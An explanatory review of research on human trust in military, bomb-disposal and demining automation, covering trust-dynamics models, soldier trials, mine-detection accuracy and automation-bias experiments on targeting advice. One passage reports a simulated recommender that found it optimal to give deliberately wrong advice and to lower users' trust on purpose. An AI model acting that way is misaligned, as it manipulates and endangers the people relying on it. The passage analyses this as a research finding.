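The recommender also needs an estimate of the person's trust, and on a real mission nobody has time to fill in a slider after each building. Bhat and colleagues use a model from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, which predicts trust from the robot's record of successes and failures. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Trust after each task follows a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on the two totals. The prediction is the average of that curve:

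trust = α ÷ (α + β)

A success adds a fixed amount to α, and a failure adds a different fixed amount to β. Guo and Yang fit these amounts and the starting values of α and β separately for each person.

Suppose someone starts with totals of 6 and 4, so trust is 0.60, and a success adds 1 to the first total while a failure adds 3 to the second. After a success, the totals are 7 and 4, and trust rises to 0.64. If the robot then fails, the totals are 7 and 7, and trust drops to 0.50, below where it started. Most people in Guo and Yang's data weighed failures more heavily than successes, as earlier research had also found.

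Trust becomes harder to shift as experience accumulates. A veteran with totals of 60 and 40 also has trust of 0.60, but the same failure would lower it only to 0.58. If the robot's reliability stays constant, trust eventually settles at

(r × s) ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the robot's reliability, s is what a success adds and f is what a failure adds. For the person in the example, trust settles at 0.75 if the robot is right 90 percent of the time and at 0.44 if it is right 70 percent of the time. If calibrated trust means trust equal to reliability, this person will never reach it, however long the partnership lasts. In the model, only people who give successes and failures equal weight do. A slider rating of 75 may not mean that a person expects the robot to be right three times in four, however, so the gap could partly reflect how people use the scale.

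The veteran's steady trust is useful until conditions change. If dust blocks the robot's sensor and it fails ten times in a row, the newcomer's trust falls from 0.60 to 0.15 but the veteran's only to 0.46. Guo and Yang did not test such a case because they assume that the robot's ability stays constant. They also assume that the person learns at once whether the robot succeeded, which is often untrue in real reconnaissance. A patrol that avoids a building because of a robot's warning may never find out whether anyone was inside.

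Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detection was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. The model received each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that, and predicted the rest. Its average error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. It predicted poorly for "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. Four other participants, called "disbelievers", reported very low trust almost throughout.

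In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues found the same types among 45 people who played a 100-house version of the search game. The disbelievers had lower expectations of automation before they began. For people like them, a robot's record may matter less than their existing beliefs about robots.

### Good advice that turns out badly

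Any such model must define success. In the 2022 experiment, a recommendation succeeded if following it would have given a better result at that house than ignoring it. Participants' trust tended to rise and fall with success in this sense, but sound advice often fails by this standard. At a site with a 40 percent threat, Ana should send the armoured robot. Six times out of ten there is nobody inside, so the robot only delays her by 15 seconds and the advice counts as a failure. If her trust starts at 0.60 and follows the worked example, correct advice at this site will lower it to 0.53 on average.

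This resembles the position of an airport officer who searches dozens of harmless bags for each real threat. It also explains an odd result in Bhat and colleagues' simulations. When the simulated person and the recommender were both extremely averse to injury, trust was generally low even though their priorities matched, because at low threat levels their caution usually looked like wasted time.

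Software that predicts trust can also influence it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a similar mission in which the recommender assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends. When trust was low, its best strategy was therefore to recommend the wrong action, and it also had an incentive to lower trust deliberately. Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust, which was largest early in the mission.

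Their correction removes one perverse incentive but may create another, because advice can gain trust without being good. At Ana's 40 percent site, a recommendation to go straight in will look right six times out of ten, so a reward for gaining trust favours the more dangerous advice. The later versions of the search game omit this reward. They assume that people who distrust the software use their own judgement, so misleading them would do little to improve the software's results as long as its priorities match theirs.

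### Soldiers with robotic combat vehicles

In the field, soldiers may avoid the automation altogether. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2020 study of 12 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado. Eight formed four crews, each with an operator and a gunner, who controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside crewed ones. The other four operated the crewed vehicles. The exercise involved live-fire gunnery and tactical training, not scouting, but it showed how soldiers treat automation they have just learned to use.

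The crews reached the qualifying score of 70 out of 100 in 23 of 28 engagements, and the least experienced crew accounted for four of the five failures. But the crews did many tasks by hand, despite substantial training on the automated systems. Operators gave the robotic vehicles an average of 1.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness and 1.4 for autonomous capability, where 4 was neutral. Gunners were less negative, at 3.5 and 2.0.

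The soldiers had practical reasons for not relying more on the automation. They worried about safety and reliability, displays malfunctioned, and they could not always tell why a system had failed. The vehicles also had to drive slowly in autonomous mode. The soldiers' choice does not look like algorithm aversion, because nobody had shown that the automation was as good as they were, and driving by hand may well have been better. The good gunnery scores are weak evidence about the automation, since the crews did so much without it.

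Gunners rated the vehicles' self-driving poorly although they had not used it themselves. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion. Guo and Yang's model leaves out this influence because it updates trust only from the robot's own successes and failures. In a platoon, one operator's bad experience with a robot could lower the trust of soldiers who had never used it.

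### Drone operators with a better or worse target identifier

If trust follows reliability as closely as the model predicts, operators should trust a detector that is right 90 percent of the time noticeably more than one that is right 70 percent. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* with 22 qualified US Army drone operators, using the Army's simulator for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. Each operator spent an hour searching a crowded area for an important target while an automated identifier reported the positions of possible enemy armoured personnel carriers, which the operator had to confirm or rule out on camera. Ten percent of the alerts were false for half the operators, and 30 percent were false for the other half.

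The two groups' scores did not differ on either of two standard trust questionnaires, but operators with the better identifier agreed more strongly with some individual statements, such as that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain. The difference in trust also seemed larger among the most tired operators, most of whom came to the simulator after working more than 12 hours that day. But Wilson and colleagues divided 22 people by both accuracy and three levels of fatigue, which left fewer than four per group on average, so the fatigue result is only a lead for further research.

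The questionnaire result does not show that reliability is unimportant to professionals. Pandemic restrictions cut recruitment from a planned 34 participants to 22, a sample that could easily miss a moderate effect. An hour may also have been too short for participants to tell the identifiers apart. In 20 alerts, an operator would have seen about two false ones in one group and six in the other, and could dismiss each after a look at the camera feed. By contrast, participants in the search game had 40 sites per mission, and the screen showed the correct answer after each one.

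### What a simulated mission can and cannot show

The game's great advantage is that researchers know what is inside every building, so they can tell whether each recommendation was sound. They can also give the same person three different recommenders and measure trust after every site. In the field, equipment, terrain and crews all vary at once, so the Fort Carson study could show that soldiers avoided the automation, but not how much each cause contributed.

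The game is much less informative about how far soldiers would trust a particular robot, or where they would set their thresholds. The students weighed 15 seconds against 5 points of an on-screen soldier's health, and in the 2022 experiment they could also earn a bonus of up to 10 dollars. A squad leader has to weigh the lives of people in the next room, and online volunteers are no closer to that position than students are. More than half of the sites held a threat, so participants often saw that precautions were useful. On a real patrol where most buildings are empty, caution would more often seem like a waste of time.

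Nothing in the game breaks down either, whereas breakdowns were a main source of distrust at Fort Carson. Participants also play alone with one recommender. Webb and Hunt note that most trust research pairs one person with one machine and that relatively few experiments have used several real mobile robots.

The finding that recommendations barely affected performance may not apply to soldiers either. In Bhat and colleagues' simulations, the drone's reports clustered around 10 percent for empty sites and 90 percent for occupied ones. If the game was similar, participants could usually decide from the drone's report alone, and Ana and Ben would nearly always have agreed. A recommendation matters more when the scan is ambiguous, and a bad one can then do more harm. The general findings are the most likely to apply to soldiers. For example, people judge advice by how it turned out and lose trust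 in a recommender whose priorities conflict with theirs.

### Trials with soldiers in 2026

Armies are now testing such teams on a much larger scale. In July 2026, the US Army gathered almost 10,000 American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand soldiers in the Mojave Desert to test drones, self-driving vehicles and command systems that use AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*). In August, soldiers at Fort Bragg tested uncrewed systems for breaching obstacles (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). A later live-fire demonstration in Germany combined drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*).

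A South Korean exercise in October came closest to the search game. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes reconnaissance drones that sent live footage to a command post for AI-assisted targeting. Mortars and explosive drones then attacked. The decision was whether to strike, so a false alarm could do far more harm than a 15-second delay. Army leaders said they still had to solve a shortage of operators and problems making the systems work together.

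Large exercises are good at exposing problems of that kind. To find out whether soldiers use a machine's advice well, an army also has to record each recommendation, what the soldier did about it and what was really there.

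## Bomb disposal: remote control, partial autonomy and mine detection

In bomb disposal, a technician steers the robot, looks through its cameras and decides what it should touch, usually without recommendations from the machine. The main difficulty is therefore working at a distance. Automation now handles some of the driving and part of the search for mines. In mine detection, people again have to judge a machine's findings, and people may later walk or farm on ground where the software found no mines.

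### How a disposal team uses a robot

The details depend on the device, but a job with a robot generally has four steps:

1. Approach: the team stays at a distance while one member drives the robot to the suspicious object.
2. Inspection: the operator views the object from different sides, and the team discusses what it might be.
3. Manipulation: the operator uses the robot's arm to open a door, clear away whatever hides the object, or move the object itself.
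4. Withdrawal: the operator brings the robot back, and the team decides whether to send it again.

If the robot can't do the job, a person has to go. A robot that breaks down on the way can leave the team worse off than if they had not sent it. An Army team leader, one of the technicians Carpenter interviewed, said that a robot might lose its connection, get stuck or become tangled in a line it was laying, and that someone might then have to retrieve it. That person has to deal with both the original device and a disabled robot. After reading his transcript, the team leader asked Carpenter to change "always" to "can" in his remark that "you always have problems with them".

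### What remote control takes away

Remote control makes it harder to judge how far away an object is, feel a part give way, glance to the side and stop at once than when working on it in person. An ordinary camera gives a flat picture, so the operator has to judge depth from shadows or a second viewpoint. The operator also can't see anything beyond the edge of the screen. Without force feedback, which makes the controls push back when the arm meets resistance, the operator can't feel a grip slipping and has to see it instead.

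The fourth loss is immediate response, because there is a delay between a command and its visible result. Suppose a robot moves at half a metre per second, the picture takes half a second to reach the operator, and a command takes half a second to reach the robot. When the operator sees the robot arrive at the object and releases the control, the robot is 25 centimetres further on, and it travels another 25 before it stops. An operator who sees no response may also push the control again. The robot then carries out both commands and appears to lurch forward by itself, even though it is working correctly.

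Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, interviewed 13 expert operators of remote-controlled arms about such problems. Four worked in the nuclear industry, and three each in underwater work, surgery and ordnance disposal. One disposal operator noticed no delay over a fibre-optic cable, but delays of up to one or two seconds by radio. This matters when the robot opens a car door, because its grip can slip once the door swings, and the operator has less than a second to correct it. By radio, the operator may see the slip too late. This operator's team solved the problem by taping and zip-tying a crowbar to the robot and hooking the door open.

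A cable removes the delay but restricts where the robot can go. Operators can also adapt to delay by making a small movement and waiting for the picture to update before making the next. Operators of underwater robots had learned to replace parts and join connectors this way despite a fault that caused a two-second delay. However, they had plenty of time and a mistake on the seabed was unlikely to hurt anyone, while a bomb disposal team may have to work quickly.

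Operators also find it hard to tell delay from a lost signal or a fault, because in each case the picture doesn't match the command they sent. An Army specialist told Carpenter that losing the link for two or three seconds left her disoriented. She had learned to take a breath, turn the cameras and work out where the robot was before carrying on. Another soldier had seen robots start spinning in circles and never found out why.

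### Frustration and attachment

That soldier said that if his team felt anything towards its robots, "it would be anger and frustration". An Air Force technician had little confidence in his robot because its batteries died or it swerved out of control and hit things.

Carpenter also heard technicians speak of their robots with affection. Some joked that they could tell who was driving a robot from the way it moved. One named his robot Fido and looked after it as he would a dog. A team that often slept in its truck named its robot Danielle, as a joke about loneliness. Naming seemed more common in younger teams and with robots a team had used for a long time. But the technicians knew they were joking, and Carpenter found that they did not judge a robot's abilities as they would a colleague's.

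The technicians had practical reasons for not wanting to lose a robot, including having to learn a new one's quirks. When a bomb destroyed a Navy technician's robot, he felt angry, a little sad and glad that it had not been a person. The loss also left him "one step closer to having to get out of the truck". An observer could easily mistake such practical caution for attachment. Comparing teams that have a spare robot with teams that don't could help separate the two, since an attached operator should hesitate to risk a robot even with a spare in the truck. Carpenter's interviews did not include such a comparison, and they describe robots from more than a decade ago.

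### What makes expert operators trust a machine

The operators in Louca and colleagues' study most valued a thorough engineering understanding of what the system can and cannot do. The researchers gave each feature or practice 3 points if an operator treated it as essential, 2 if important, 1 if useful and −3 if the operator rejected it. Engineering understanding averaged 2.54 across all 13 operators, and all three disposal operators considered it essential. They also wanted warnings about the state of the machine and cameras with a fixed overview of the scene.

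Testing and training that gradually become riskier and more realistic also scored high (1.85), as did many hours of practice with a machine that rarely malfunctions (1.54). Operators valued these more than most added technology. But the scores can be misleading, because a feature that someone did not mention counted as zero and one rejection cancelled a vote for "essential". Force feedback scored zero because five operators wanted it and three did not. Virtual-reality headsets ranked near the bottom because two of the 13 operators rejected them.

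*Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2019) summarises early interviews for a Naval Postgraduate School project, in which US disposal technicians gave similar answers. They said that hands-on experience was critical and that a machine's reputation within the team mattered as much as personal experience. They preferred simple equipment and rejected new systems in favour of older ones they trusted. That preference is reasonable when only the older system has a track record, but it makes it hard for a better machine to build one.

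Anderson and Mun proposed publishing a trust score for each machine as a substitute for experience, with up to 100 points each for its hardware, algorithms and communication links. They had not yet tested whether it worked. A single score could make people more willing to try a new robot, but it gives them little information about where the robot will fail. People need that information to calibrate their trust, and the operators who asked for an engineering understanding of their machines needed it too.

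### From steering to supervising

Robots can operate at several levels between full remote control and full autonomy. *CMMAD Usability Case Study in Support of Countermine and Hazard Sensing* (Walker and Gertman, 2010) describes two weeks of trials in which Idaho National Laboratory tested such levels with soldiers at a US Army test site. The laboratory had installed its control software, which offered four modes, on a PackBot and a Talon. Each robot had an arm that carried a sensor for metal, mines or explosives.

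| Mode | What the person does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Steers the robot and its arm | Carries out the commands |
| Safe mode | Steers the robot and its arm | Slows down near obstacles and prevents collisions |
| Target mode | Marks a destination on a map | Plans a route and drives there |
| Autonomous mode | Sets a task, such as sweeping an area for mines | Carries out the whole task |

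The participants were five soldiers and one ordnance expert, each with less than 45 minutes of training. In one trial, five of them looked for hidden explosives and could switch between safe mode and target mode. Four preferred to steer the robot themselves while searching, and four let it drive itself home afterwards, while the fifth had forgotten that it could. All of them took manual control for close inspection. They pushed the joystick all the way when driving but moved the arm in small steps.

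In the mine-detection trial, the robot scanned the ground, classified what it found and kept away from suspected mines. The three participants reported about half as much mental effort in target mode as when they steered the robot, and most preferred target mode. Walker and Gertman concluded that people want more control when they have to interpret sensor readings or decide where to place a sensor, and less when the software does that for them.

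The experts in Louca and colleagues' study made a similar distinction. Nuclear operators accepted pre-programmed movements, checked by a second person, for bringing an arm close to its target, but wanted full control once the arm touched anything. One gave the example of screwing on a nut, where the operator needs to feel whether the thread has caught properly.

Driving is easier to automate than manipulation because the robot mostly has to avoid touching things, and it can usually stop safely if something goes wrong. Manipulation requires contact, which changes the situation. An object may be heavier than it looks, stick to the ground or break apart, and stopping halfway through lifting it may be no safer than continuing. Homemade bombs also vary in design, so software has fewer similar examples to learn from than it does for roads and obstacles. These are probably the main reasons humans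 have kept control of manipulation longest.

All the participants in Idaho's trials trusted the system and wanted the Army to field it, and one trusted it "completely". These opinions are hard to interpret because the usability paper gives no figures for how many mines the robot found or missed. Bad weather and technical problems cut the mine trial short, some of the marking functions did not work, and the robot mapped blades of grass as obstacles. One participant would not have used it in the field without a camera. The simulated minefields also had a mine every 2.5 or 3 metres, so participants could see the detector respond repeatedly, which would not happen on a road with one mine in ten kilometres. A decade later, soldiers who controlled armed vehicles in a demanding live-fire exercise at Fort Carson rated their automation far lower.

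Software may also begin to advise technicians about the device itself. *Human-Machine Teaming*, a personal view on the website of EOD COE, a NATO-affiliated disposal centre, forecasts that AI will predict a bomb's likely configuration from past incidents. People would still make the final decision, so that the team does not overlook a rare or worst-case design, and would maintain their manual skills. But bomb makers change their designs quickly, as Carpenter notes. Predictions from past incidents would be least reliable for new designs, and technicians would also have the least experience for checking those predictions.

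### Knowing when to step in

Once a robot drives itself, its operator has to decide when to help it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this decision with 27 staff and students from two Australian research institutions. The participants watched a robot explore four simulated tunnels and could help it once per tunnel by giving it a new destination. Each mission included a planned failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

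| Group | Timing of help | Effect on area explored | Average confidence (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 novices | Earliest | No significant difference from the robot alone | 7.0 |
| 11 intermediates | Later, closer to the failure | Better than the robot alone | 4.2 |
| 5 experienced operators | Later, closer to the failure | Better than the robot alone | 6.8 |

Novices tended to intervene as soon as the robot stopped or came close to an obstacle. Experienced operators gave it time to free itself and were better at pointing it away from the problem. Novices were as confident as experienced operators, although only 19 participants gave confidence ratings. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

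The experiment may exaggerate the harm of stepping in early. A novice who helped too soon had used up their only intervention before the real failure happened, while an actual operator could step in again. The statistical tests also seem to treat each person's four missions as if four different people had done them, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The experienced operators' patience may not suit bomb disposal. Waiting 20 seconds for a robot to free itself is harmless in an empty tunnel, but could be dangerous if its arm is pressing against a device.

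Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. That works when the software can detect a problem, such as the wheels turning while the robot stays still. In the tunnel where the robot did better alone, the planned failure was for it to drive back through a passage it had already explored. This might not have triggered a request for help because the robot wasn't stuck, and only a few participants noticed the mistake.

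### Finding mines from the air

Mine clearance covers far more ground than a bomb disposal call. *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military cleared 1,347 hectares in September 2026. The country's new plan covers 132,000 square kilometres, which would take the military alone about 800 years at that rate. *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* (Hewitson and Timtchenko, 2026) argues that older clearance methods no longer suit modern devices.

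Robots can work much faster when an army only needs a way through. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *30 km déminés en deux nuits* that ground robots in a Ukrainian counter-offensive in the Donetsk region spent two nights on demining that would have taken two companies of engineers about a week. An attacking force may accept some remaining risk in exchange for speed, but a family returning to its farm needs the whole field to be safe, including the parts no soldier would have crossed.

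Civilian mine clearance, or humanitarian demining, therefore goes through several stages. Surveyors first collect evidence about where mines are likely to be, without entering the suspected area. If necessary, a technical survey team then uses detectors or machines on the ground to confirm the hazard and find its limits. Clearance teams then remove the hazard. Drones can help teams decide where to look and reduce the area that people must search by hand, but *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as support for surveys, not a replacement for clearance.

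Much of the recent research uses ordinary cameras to look for the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that aircraft or artillery scatter over a wide area. Its construction makes it hard to detect, according to Binghamton University, where researchers trained an image-recognition program to find it in drone photographs. They tested one version trained only on images of the mine and another also trained on pictures of everyday objects. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports the results as recall, the share of mines found, and precision, another name for positive predictive value. The table shows what these results would mean for 100 mines.

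| Version and test images | Recall | Precision | Mines missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine images only, familiar data | 93% | 57% | 7 | about 70 |
| Mine images only, newly collected images | 24% | 74% | 76 | about 8 |
| With everyday objects, familiar data | 85% | 94% | 15 | about 5 |
| With everyday objects, newly collected images | 14% | 80% | 86 | about 4 |

On new images, both versions missed at least three-quarters of the mines. A larger share of the first version's alarms were correct, so someone who looked only at precision would have thought it was doing better. Thomas Pingel, one of the researchers, said that scores of 80 or 90 percent are easy to get without a separate set of test images.

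Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier detector whose accuracy fell from 99.3 to 71.5 percent on completely unfamiliar images. They also found that faulty data can make such drops look worse than they are. In a widely used collection of mine photographs, the labels for two types of mine were swapped in the images from new locations. Correcting the labels raised the average score of one family of detectors on those images by about 25 percentage points.

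After fixing the collection, the researchers compared 35 versions of detection software on familiar images from Italy and unfamiliar ones from the United States. A different detector did best in each country, and the best one on the American images found only 67.5 percent of the mines there. The two studies used different images, so their results of 67.5 and 24 percent don't show which program is better, but they do suggest that a clearance organisation should test a detector on its own terrain before using it.

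These results also cover only mines that a camera could see. Detection gets worse when vegetation or soil partly covers a mine, and a fully buried one requires other sensors, such as metal detectors or ground-penetrating radar.

### When nobody will look again

A robot operator who overlooks something can drive back for another look, and soldiers who follow a scouting robot into a building search it again. But once authorities have declared a field safe, a farmer may plough it without another search. The United Nations' International Mine Action Standards therefore define clearance as removing or destroying all explosive hazards in a specified area, down to a specified depth. Authorities may release some land after a survey alone, but only if they have made all reasonable effort to establish that no hazard remains.

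Flying over the same field repeatedly helps less than independent searches would, because leaves that hide a mine on the first flight will probably hide it on the third as well. If each flight had an independent 67.5 percent chance of finding each mine, three flights would miss only about 3 percent of them. A second search helps most if it uses a different method, such as a metal detector on the ground.

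It is also risky to assume a field is safe because the software finds no mines. Suppose earlier evidence suggests a 10 percent chance that a field contains a single visible mine. If a detector with 67.5 percent recall finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3.5 percent. With 24 percent recall, it falls only to about 8 percent, and either chance is too high to open the field to the public.

However, even a weak detector can help find minefields. If a field contains ten visible mines and the software has an independent 24 percent chance of spotting each, it has a 94 percent chance of spotting at least one. One detection is enough to send a clearance team, who would then have to find the rest. A drone survey can therefore justify adding ground to the map of suspected minefields, but it is a poor reason to remove any.

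## Accepting and rejecting machine advice about targets

An officer who doubts a machine's advice about a target may have nothing to check it against except the picture the machine has already analysed, whereas a mine survey team that doubts its software can send someone with a metal detector. Five experiments have simulated the officer's position, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people usually gave up their own judgement when a robot disagreed, although the robot was guessing. In another, military personnel trusted a machine less than human colleagues. In a third, a machine's labels made no detectable difference.

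### When changing an answer is a mistake

In three of the experiments, a participant decides whether a target is hostile, receives advice and then answers again. The second answer is informative mainly when the advice contradicts the first answer. A participant who then switches has used the advice correctly if it is right, and has shown automation bias if it is wrong. A participant who keeps the first answer has shown algorithm aversion if the advice is right, and has correctly rejected the advice if it is wrong.

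This scoring is convenient, but it counts some sensible decisions as errors. Suppose that a person is right 70 percent of the time and a machine 90 percent, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree,

probability that the machine is right = (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the participant should switch to the machine's answer every time, and will still be wrong in about one disagreement in five. If the machine is right only half the time, the participant should never switch. The right choice depends on which of the two is more often right, and a participant who doesn't know how accurate the machine is has to guess.

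How readily people switch to the machine's advice is different from how well they tell good advice from bad, just as an alarm's threshold is different from its sensitivity. Someone who switches more readily will show more automation bias and less algorithm aversion, while someone who is better at recognising bad advice can show less of both. Readers cannot distinguish these effects in a study that reports only how often people switched.

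### Advice that people could not check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a difficult task in which participants could not check their answers. They saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, each for 0.65 seconds. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a wavy line for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. They answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

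The robot had told participants it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it could not see the images, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree with participants in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not they were right. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

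| | Students in a laboratory | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their decision about the missile when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to rounds where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy across all rounds was probably about 63 percent for the students and 53 percent for the online participants.

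The students' results imply that they abandoned about 72 percent of their wrong answers and 53 percent of their right ones, so they had some sense of when they had made a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency in the online group, but the percentages for that group imply the opposite, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain. In both groups, people who switched had been less confident in their first answer (about 50 out of 100) than people who kept theirs (about 66).

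Participants probably could not have worked out in 12 rounds that the robot was guessing. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would agree with a person who was right 70 percent of the time in about eight rounds, while the guessing robot agreed in six. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If they believed the robot was better, switching was reasonable, but they were mistaken to believe it without evidence. The experiment therefore shows how much people will trust an unfamiliar machine, but is less informative about machines whose record they know.

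The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students responded the same way to a life-sized humanoid and to a projection of it. Online, people changed their answers in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box, and in 68 or 69 percent of disagreements with robots that talked to them throughout.

People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that bad advice is more likely to prevent a justified strike than to cause an unjustified one. But this is only a difference in degree, and the participants were not under fire or under orders.

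### Advice that people could check

In other experiments, participants had enough evidence to reach the right answer without help. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports tests in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance patrol from 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon. The cadet watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger came near the patrol, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

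The stranger carried a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software adds, and the researchers had made some of the labels wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets relied on their own eyes, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong.

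The results do not show that the cadets could reliably identify objects by eye. In one scene, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. The statistical model implies that, in the clearer footage, cadets were right about 93 percent of the time when the object was a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera. If so, they shot most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels could have improved their accuracy considerably in this scene, but apparently did not. In the other scene, cadets were right about 95 percent of the time in the clearer footage, so labels could hardly have improved their accuracy.

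The study could also have missed a moderate effect, so its result is better described as "no detectable difference" than as "no difference". For the clearer footage of the cabin scene, the estimated effect of correct labels was exactly zero compared with the average of all three labelling conditions, but the margin of error runs from cutting the odds of a right decision by about a third to raising them by half. Raising the odds by half would take a cadet from 50 percent correct to 60 percent, an improvement that would matter to an army.

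*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest of the five experiments, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

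People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the 58 to 67 percent in the drone experiments, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted people in about half of the rounds, and they could have switched in up to 46 percent of those. That is still lower than in the drone experiments, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the published figures.

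Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's knowledge of AI affects their use of it. They expected people with no knowledge to be wary, people with a little to be overconfident in AI, and people with a lot to know its limits. To test this, they combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI and experience of using it into a single score. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest score.

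That pattern fits the theory, but the measure counts good and bad switches alike, so a person who switches less often may be rejecting more bad advice or more good advice. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. Among them, the share of AI-prompted changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

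Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice aircraft wrong later switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right. This difference is desirable, since people who are good at a task have less to gain from advice.

### What the West Point percentages count

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

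| Measure | Out of which trials | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, raw | All easy trials with AI advice (516 and 1,592) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted | Only easy trials with wrong AI advice (870 in total) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, raw | All easy trials with AI advice (516 and 1,592) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour. The raw figures divide bad switches (20 for cadets and 143 for civilians) by all the easy trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The adjusted figures leave those trials out, which roughly doubles the percentages. They also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

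Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, but the figure is much too high for that. It appears to include every cadet who answered correctly at first, received advice that confirmed the answer and sensibly kept it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, there should be about 519 trials, and the analysis has 516. It therefore seems to include all the trials in which cadets and the AI already agreed.

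By a rough estimate, most of the cases that the study counts as aversion could be trials in which cadets already agreed with the advice. Suppose that the advice was correct in half of the 516 trials (258) and that cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in the practice rounds. Cadets would then have already agreed with the correct advice about 199 times. Only about 30 of the 229 such cases would be real rejections, out of 59 opportunities to reject correct advice. The true rate could be higher or lower because the practice rounds had no time limit.

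The study found aversion far more common than bias in both groups, largely because it counted agreement as aversion. The same problem affects its conclusion that cadets and civilians were equally averse. Civilians were right only 52 percent of the time in practice, so fewer of them would have agreed with correct advice from the start, and more of their 45 percent must be real rejections. Cadets may therefore have been better than civilians at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice.

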